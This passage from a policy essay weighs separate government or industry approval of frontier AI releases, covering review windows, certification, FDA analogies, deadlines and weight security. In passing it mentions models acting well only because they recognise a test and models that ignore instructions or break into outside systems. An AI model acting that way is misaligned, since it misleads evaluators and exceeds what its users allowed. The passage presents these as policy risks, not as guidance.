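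This is a review window, like the 30 days in the president's June order. In the example, the extra 15 days would allow another 150 attempts, for a total of 190. If the model's true success rate were 20%, 190 attempts would almost certainly show that it was over the limit, but they would not be enough to distinguish a rate of 7.5% from one of 10%. The developer could launch the model once the period ended.

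If a review cannot block a release and lapses at a deadline, it constrains a developer only when the reviewer has enough staff to carry it out. Suppose a board has twenty testers and needs ten for each model. If four companies submit models in the same month, the board can examine only two, and the other two are released untested. The shortage could get worse if AI speeds up AI development, because companies would submit new models more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a frontier developer's proposal for federal rules, notes that the proposal opens with the prospect of AI speeding up AI development and bases its other claims on it.

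Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, argues for mandatory vetting. This would cover the developers with the most to hide, who have the least reason to volunteer under the present system. It would also end the unfairness of delaying a company that cooperates while its rival launches. But compulsory access does not make up for a shortage of testers. If a law required all four companies to submit their models, two could still release theirs unexamined unless the law also required approval or paid for more staff.

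### An industry body on the Wall Street model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA collects fees from its members, writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

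FINRA has a limited form of release authority. An investment bank generally may not take part in a public share offering that falls under FINRA's rules on underwriters' pay until FINRA says it has no objection to the terms. An AI body could delay the release of the model in the example past Monday if it had a similar rule, but not if it only published testing standards.

An industry body can pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models, and it can change its tests without waiting for Congress. But an AI body might have six important members, including Hassabis's own company, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and gets little of its income from any one of them. If each of the six paid a sixth of the budget, the body would find it hard to delay one member's release for eight weeks because of three successful attacks.

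FINRA's record also shows that a self-regulator can fail to use strong powers. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received warnings years earlier about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars, but had missed opportunities to investigate him.

American law limits how much power a private body can have on its own. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it likely that the Constitution forbids a private organisation to put a company out of business without government review. Blocking a model's release is less drastic than expulsion, but it could affect a small developer similarly. An AI standards body that can block releases would therefore need a government agency with enough expertise to review its refusals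 quickly.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Developers could operate without a certificate, but would face the ordinary risk of being sued. A government body would check the certifiers and could withdraw their licences.

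The certifier in the example could withhold its certificate until the tests were finished, but the developer could still launch on Monday. The inconclusive result would leave the developer without legal protection for eight weeks. This is flexible because a company can accept the risk if it is confident in its model or wait if it has doubts.

Liability works less well for enormous harms. Suppose launching eight weeks early is worth $200 million to the developer, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use the model in those weeks to cause $500 billion in damage. The average harm is $500 million, which is more than the early launch is worth. But if the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, its own average loss would be $20 million, and it would launch. These invented figures illustrate Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay in full.

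Certifiers would also compete for customers, and a lenient one might attract more. Ball's answer is to have the government supervise the certifiers, but the supervisors would have to be able to recognise lenient testing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that repeating some of the tests would be a better check than inspecting paperwork. The design seems best suited to the moderate harms that make up most lawsuits, with some other power held in reserve for catastrophes.

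### What made drug approval work

Supporters of licensing often ask for an "FDA for AI". Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the drug regulator. They define approval regulation as compulsory minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The system therefore needs both the power to refuse a licence and an experiment that can show whether the product is good enough.

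The 1962 drug law required companies to prove new medicines effective through adequate and well-controlled studies. When the FDA applied the same standard to medicines it had let onto the market since 1938, it judged roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years. The requirement forced companies to pay for evidence they would not otherwise have produced, and made it easier for buyers to trust the medicines that passed.

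Drug trials can provide this evidence because a medicine is a fixed substance, and the patients in a trial are fairly similar to later patients. Most side effects also harm the person who takes the drug, and a single company is responsible for it. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits this pattern badly in four ways:

- Regulators would find it hard to define the product, which could be the weights, the model with its filters, or an application that somebody else builds on it.
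- Nobody can list all the possible harms or attach reliable probabilities to them.
- The risks can spread to people who never used the model.
- Developers, cloud providers and application builders share the work, so no one company controls everything that affects safety.

The second problem, probably the most serious for an approver, is that test results give less assurance about an AI model than about a drug. If 3,000 trial patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the regulator can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, the same calculation is much less reassuring, because an attacker, unlike a random user, will keep looking for the one method that the testers did not try.

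Carpenter and Ezell object to simply copying the drug approval system, but they do not rule out approval for AI. They expect that better tests and experience with other AI rules could remove some of the obstacles. Supporters of licensing can argue that the requirement itself would lead to better tests, because a developer that needs good evidence to sell its model will pay for research into how to get it. That is plausible, but the developer would gain just as much from a poor test that its model could pass.

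These arguments favour starting with dangers that testers can measure. A limit on how often a model takes over a simulated network is imperfect, but two competent laboratories testing the same model would probably get similar results. An approver would find it much harder to justify a general judgement that a model is safe, or a judgement about a danger such as deception, where a model might behave well because it recognised the test.

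### Is a refusal a restraint on speech?

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are official orders that forbid publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said this would damage national security. A developer might claim the same protection if the government blocked its model.

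It is unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of another appeals court had ruled 2–1 that export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. That court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

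Some decisions also favour regulators. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

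A refusal based on the network test would have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge because the test concerns what the model can do, while a refusal based on the model's political answers would probably fail. Developers have their strongest free-speech argument when they publish weights, since that resembles publishing code much more than selling access to a hosted service does. Published weights are also the hardest kind of release to reverse.

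Even if courts treated a release as speech, some kinds of licensing might be lawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide within a short, fixed period. To ban a film, the board itself had to go to court and prove its case, and that court had to rule promptly.

None of the bills clearly follows this pattern. The FRONTIER Act partly does, because its orders expire and the government has the burden of proof at the department's hearing. But the developer has to bring the lawsuit, and courts may not review a provisional order before the final order, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. An approval requirement with no deadline, which is how the MONITOR Act works on a simple reading, would be more vulnerable to legal challenge.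 Congress could reduce the risk fairly easily by adding a deadline and making the government go to court to extend it.

### Why Congress has to be explicit

A president cannot create a licensing system without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute gave him that power. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by calling its review voluntary.

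An agency would also have trouble basing the power on an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Deciding which frontier models Americans may use would very likely be such a power. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. These decisions make it risky to build a permanent system on export law, which Congress did not write with hosted AI models in mind.

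The bills would solve most of this problem by naming the official and the power, but vague wording could still leave the power unclear. If Congress wants CAISI to limit the growth of models' capabilities, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, it should write that into the statute rather than expect the agency to derive such a limit from a general duty to promote safety. Precise wording would also let the developer see in advance what the approver may ask for.

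### Writing the doubtful case into the law

A law could settle the example in advance by allowing the approver one extension of up to eight weeks, if the approver states in writing which test is unfinished and what result would be enough for approval. When the extension ends, the approver would have to give a decision with reasons or persuade a judge that it needs more time. This would suit the network test, where more attempts will eventually give an answer. It would not help with a question that nobody knows how to test, and an approver should not be able to use such a question to delay a model forever.

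During the extension, the developer could offer the model to vetted security companies, or to the public without the tools it needs to attack a network. It should not publish the weights, because it could not recall them if a bad result came in week six. If the approver had not answered by the end of the extension, a reasonable default would be to let a hosted service launch, subject to an emergency order, and to keep the weights private until the approver agreed.

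The law also has to prevent developers from causing the doubt themselves. Under a review window, a company gains by handing over the model late, limiting the number of test attempts, or changing the model partway through. The review period should start only when the approver has the final version and can run its tests at the agreed speed. It should restart if the developer changes the model in a way that could affect the results.

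## What does separate approval cost in time and security?

Restarting the review whenever the developer changes the model makes it more reliable, but customers wait longer for the result. The approver also becomes a second organisation with access to a model that criminals and foreign spies would like to steal. Separate approval therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify the delay and the added risk of theft.

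### How much of a lead does a review use up?

Developers fear delay mainly because a rival may catch up. One measure of how soon that could happen is the gap between the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

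Other measures give a longer lead. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen.

The table shows what share of the lead a review would take.

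| Estimate of the lead | 12-day review | 30-day review | 45-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 19% | 47% | 70% |
| 93 days | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Four months | 10% | 25% | 37% |
| Nine months | 4% | 11% | 16% |

The president's June order allows up to 30 days for government review, and Senator Warner's bill would allow 45. GPT-5.6 entered limited preview on 26 June, and 12 days later, on 8 July, The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reported its clearance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, counts about 20 organisations that could use the model from the first day of the preview.

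These percentages exaggerate the loss if the developer keeps working during the review. Each model then comes out 30 days later, but the delays don't accumulate, so the lead shrinks once, to about 63 days, and stays there. If each review also held up work on the next model, four releases a year would add up to 120 days of delay, more than the whole lead. Developers also test their models before release, and an approver who works alongside them adds less delay than the full length of the review.

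By another measure, the lead had almost disappeared. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available as a service in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Raschka used another of the firm's indexes, which is designed for comparisons over time. A developer who says that a month's delay would lose the race and a critic who says it would hardly matter can therefore each cite a credible index.

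### A break-even rule

A strict drug regulator may deprive patients of helpful treatments and a lax one may let unsafe drugs reach them, as a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out. An AI approver can make both mistakes, and its review takes time even when it makes neither. For a single release, approval pays if:

p × c × H > D + (1 − p) × w × V

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents. Here p is the chance that the release is dangerous, c is the share of dangerous releases that the approver catches after the developer has missed them, and H is the harm avoided by each catch. On the right side, D is the value lost to delay, w is the share of safe releases that the approver wrongly refuses, and V is the value lost in each wrong refusal.

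The sepsis company can work this out in missed infections instead of money. Suppose its forty hospitals together treat 160 dialysis patients with sepsis a month. A version that misses 14% of these cases instead of 8% would miss almost ten more a month, or about 58 more if nobody notices for six months. The medical safety officer's test, with its limit of 30 missed cases in 300, catches 39 of every 40 such versions and wrongly rejects one good version in eleven.

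The case for approval is hardest to make if every good update is an urgent repair that would lower the miss rate from 14% to 8%. Each day of delay then adds about a third of a missed case, so a two-day review adds 0.64. A wrongly refused version arrives two weeks late, which adds 4.5 missed cases, or an average of 0.4 per good version. Approval is still worthwhile if more than about 2% of updates are dangerous. But this threshold rises to about 11% if the hospitals would notice the fault in a dangerous update within a month. Good monitoring after release can therefore provide some of the benefit of approval before it.

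The figures are far less certain for a frontier model, and the ones used here are invented. This example assumes that one release in 100 is dangerous, the approver catches half of those, and each catch avoids $10 billion of harm. It also assumes that the review takes 30 days at $1 million a day, and that the approver wrongly refuses 5% of safe models, at a cost of $200 million each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

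| Assumption | Harm prevented per release | Cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50 million | $40 million |
| The review takes 45 days | $50 million | $55 million |
| The review takes 12 days | $50 million | $22 million |
| The approver catches a quarter of dangerous models | $25 million | $40 million |
| One release in 1,000 is dangerous | $5 million | $40 million |
| Each catch avoids $100 billion of harm | $500 million | $40 million |

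Shortening the review helps, but whether approval is worthwhile depends mostly on p and H. The approver's catch rate can at most double from 50%, and a review is unlikely to take ten times as long as planned. Informed people, however, could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how likely a disaster is, and by another factor of ten about how bad it would be. Someone who doubts the estimate of p can instead calculate the value at which approval breaks even. With the starting figures, approval is worthwhile if more than about one release in 125 is dangerous. If each catch avoids $100 billion of harm, that threshold falls to one in 1,250.

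The developer would do this calculation differently. It loses every sale it misses because of the delay, but a customer who buys from a competitor in the meantime loses only the difference between the two products. The developer also bears only part of the harm. A review can therefore leave the company worse off and everybody else better off, which is one reason to be careful with a developer's own estimate of the losses from delay.

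### What deadlines did to drug reviews

An approver's deadline limits D, but it can also reduce c. American drug regulation offers the best evidence on this. Since a 1992 law, companies have paid fees towards the cost of drug reviews, and the FDA has aimed to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of the rest within 12 months, later 10. Missing these targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

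Patients got new medicines sooner because the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees helped by paying for reviewers. FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

The deadlines also affected when officials decided. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month that chance had fallen to a twelfth of its peak, and there was no such peak before the 1992 law.

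Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, concluded that drugs approved in the rush before a deadline turned out worse. FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reports in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem (withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label), compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. In the 2012 paper, the odds of a safety withdrawal were nearly seven times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline.

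FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. For instance, difficult drugs might take longest to review and also cause the most problems later, whatever the deadline. When the economists corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and later problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

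Later work by others also supports the link. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved near a deadline (uncertainty range 1.19 to 3.05). PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces their results.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadlines not set by law. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved almost 19% of drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, including Thanksgiving in America and Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges led to more reports of hospitalisation and death, although they did not seem more novel or harder to review. The researchers think officials were trying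 to finish pending work before the end of the month or year, or before a holiday.

They roughly estimate that this haste causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives that faster access saved, so they do not conclude that regulators should slow down. If regulators are usually too strict, a hurried review might bring them closer to the right standard. A deadline effect seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

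Carpenter and colleagues explain that a hurried agency might err towards approval because a missed deadline is obvious and quickly leads to a budget cut, while a bad approval may take years to come to light. In Downing's data, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. An AI approver would face a similar imbalance. A developer would complain as soon as a 30-day deadline passed, but a weakness that an attacker discovered two years later would be hard to trace to a skipped test.

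### How an overloaded approver becomes a formality

Suppose an approver has enough staff for twelve full reviews a year, but developers submit sixteen models a year. Without a deadline, the queue grows by four models a year, and after three years a new submission waits a year for review. If the approver must meet a deadline, each review gets on average three-quarters of the work it needs. Reviewers will probably drop the slowest and most open-ended tests first, which are the most likely to reveal a danger that the developer did not look for. Outsiders cannot see that the reviews have become less thorough, because the approver still signs each release.

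CAISI is small for the job that several bills would give it. In *Check Before Launch*, a Third Way paper, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million a year and calls for at least $100 million. In 2008, the FDA expected to spend $680 million on reviewing new drugs, about half of it from company fees. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, developers could launch if CAISI did not finish its compulsory evaluation in time. Senator Warner's review window has the same weakness.

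Developers could pay for the extra staff. If a $100 million budget covered twenty reviews a year, each would cost $5 million. A developer that loses $1 million a day to delay would gain from paying this fee if it shortened the wait by a week. The 2008 drug study made a similar case for relying on staff more than on deadlines, as Psychiatric Times reports. The fee should go into a common pool, and the approver should not lose the money for being late or for refusing a model.

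Critics of the drug fees saw risks in the faster reviews. PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors, quotes a researcher at Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, who calculated that reviews of drugs later banned had shortened from about three years to one. This doesn't prove that shorter reviews caused the bans, because reviews of good drugs became shorter too, but it is a reason to track an AI approver's mistakes as well as its speed.

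Medical device certification in Europe shows how long approval can take when work piles up and the reviewer has no deadline. A 2017 regulation imposed stricter tests on devices, including many already on the market. The makers of those existing devices had to obtain new certificates by May 2024 from private certifiers called notified bodies. By October 2022 the notified bodies had a backlog, having received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. A 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, found that a certificate took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the old rules, though the association had an interest in showing that the system was too slow.

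Hospitals could have lost devices that worked well, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for passing its stricter tests to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. Many products could stay on sale for years without passing them. Certifiers kept their standards, but lawmakers postponed the tests because there were too few people to carry them out. A positive approval rule for AI could be postponed for the same reason if Congress passed it before anyone had trained the reviewers.

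An approver that runs out of time should at least have to record this openly. The register could distinguish between "approved" and "review unfinished", so that customers would know how far to rely on the approval. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a surge get a second review before the final go-ahead. Similarly, a hosted AI model cleared in the last days of a review could get a one-month provisional permit while different staff repeated the tests most likely to have been rushed, though this would not work for published weights.

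### A release needs both keys, but a thief needs only one copy

Separation makes it harder to release a model improperly. A bribed manager or an engineer with a stolen password cannot ship a model alone if the servers also require the approver's signature. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of breaking into the developer and a 2% chance of breaking into the approver. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of getting both signatures in a given year is 0.04%.

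Requiring a second organisation's approval makes an unauthorised release much less likely, but if the approver keeps its own copy of the weights, theft becomes more likely because an attacker can steal either copy. A thief also doesn't need the approver's signature. If the approver is as secure as the developer, the yearly chance of a theft rises from 2% to almost 4%. If the approver is easier to break into, with a 5% chance of theft each year, the combined chance is about 7%.

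The added risk of theft belongs in the break-even rule as another cost. If giving the approver a copy adds one chance in 1,000 of a theft that does $10 billion of damage, it costs an average of $10 million per release, as much as the wrong refusals in the earlier example. With the starting figures, that alone would eliminate the margin in favour of approval.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It describes five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Giving an approver a copy increases both the number of systems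 that hold the weights and the number of people with access. An approver who must hold a copy should meet the same security level as the developer, because attackers will choose the weaker of the two.

Separate approval creates security risks besides theft of the model's weights. Approvers often need a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to write attacks without stealing anything. Approvers' notes may describe working jailbreaks or flaws in other companies' software, and an investor could profit from knowing a planned launch date.

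An approver can also fail without being attacked. During the 43-day US government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee, although it continued reviewing those it already had. If an AI approver closed for that long under a positive approval rule, developers would lose almost half of a 93-day lead before their reviews began.

Delaying a release can create a security problem when the release is a repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for six releases. Firefox's developers publish their source code, so an attacker can study a fix before users have received the update containing it. Similarly, once a weakness in an AI system's filter is known, the developer needs to release a repair before attackers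 exploit it. The emergency route described earlier for the sepsis model would avoid most of the wait, and neither the developer nor the approver should publish details of the weakness until the repair is in place.

Requiring approval can also keep a powerful tool from people who want to find and repair flaws in software. Giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, reduces this problem, but small hospitals and volunteer programmers are unlikely to get that access.

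### Letting evaluators in without letting the weights out

An approver can test a good deal without holding a copy of the model. The least risky method is to send the model questions over a secure connection. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that questioning alone cannot support a thorough examination. An evaluator who can see the model's internal calculations, or retrain it, may find a hidden weakness that no reasonable number of questions would reveal. They recommend combining deeper access with technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as secure rooms and confidentiality agreements.

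The approver's staff could work at the developer's premises, on machines with no internet connection. They could run any test, including retraining, but could take out only a written report that a security officer had checked for secrets. The US government's unpublished framework reportedly takes a similar approach. Testing on site removes the need for a second copy of the model, but the approver would depend on the developer's computers, and the developer might watch the tests and train its next model to pass them.

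Hardware could hide the evaluator's and developer's secrets from each other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The evaluator's questions and the developer's model go in encrypted, and only the agreed results come out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined has tried out such tools with Britain's AI Security Institute. This method suits a fixed set of questions, but it is less convenient for an evaluator who wants to follow up a strange answer, because each new kind of result needs the developer's agreement.

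Splitting the approver's signing key among several people prevents a thief who steals one part from approving a release. It does not protect the weights or the approver's notes, and it can delay approval if too few key holders are available.

A backup approver could take over when the first is closed, overloaded or under attack. To stay ready, it should handle a few real reviews every year. The main risk is that developers would use it to get a second opinion after a refusal. To prevent this, an official should assign each model to one approver, and a refusal by either should bind both. A second approver would still mean that more people know the developers' secrets.

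Preparing the tests during training saves the most time, because most of the 30 days can then go to running them. Official vaccine laboratories likewise prepare before a product is authorised. The FDA does something similar through its breakthrough therapy programme, which gives companies intensive advice during trials of especially promising drugs. Chandra and colleagues found that the programme shortened the later stages of development without any apparent loss of safety.

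Involving the approver early lengthens the period in which outsiders have access to the model. If the risk of a leak grows in proportion to time, six months of access is six times as risky as one. The approver may also come to see the model as partly its own work and find it harder to refuse release. One solution is to have one group prepare the tests during training, without access to the weights, and a different group judge the results. The second group would still have to run the important tests on the final version, because a model can change a great deal in the last weeks of training.

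### Rivals beyond the approver's reach

None of these measures affects a developer that needs no approval. An American law could forbid companies to sell access to an unapproved Chinese model in the United States, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. When Moonshot's computers could not meet demand for an earlier model, Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. It planned to publish the weights the following week, which would let other organisations run and modify the model themselves (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Blocking Moonshot's service would then not stop those organisations from using the model.

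This reduces H, the harm a refusal avoids. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability would cause $10 billion of harm over the following year, spread evenly. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after 93 days, refusing the American model prevents only about a quarter of that harm. In the earlier example, the harm prevented per release would fall from $50 million to about $13 million, well below the cost. The refusal could still be worthwhile if defenders used the three months to repair the flaws the model would have found. It might also slow the rival if its developers were learning from the American model's public answers.

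Delay also does less harm when customers have alternatives. Those who cannot get a new American model can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. They lose only the difference in quality for a few weeks. If a foreign model can replace the American one for attackers, it can probably do so for many customers too. People who argue that foreign rivals make approval pointless often ignore this and count the lost sales in full.

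Rivals matter much less when the danger comes from a defect in a model rather than from its abilities. If a frontier model ignores instructions or breaks into outside systems during ordinary work, blocking it prevents harm that another company's model would not necessarily cause. The same is true of the sepsis model, because foreign competitors will not introduce its blind spot for dialysis patients into the forty hospitals.

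If an open-weight model can already do what worries an approver, a long review of the same ability in a hosted American model will prevent little harm. A short check of the hosted model's filters would be enough, and an approver with limited staff could spend the time saved on defects and on abilities that no available model yet has.
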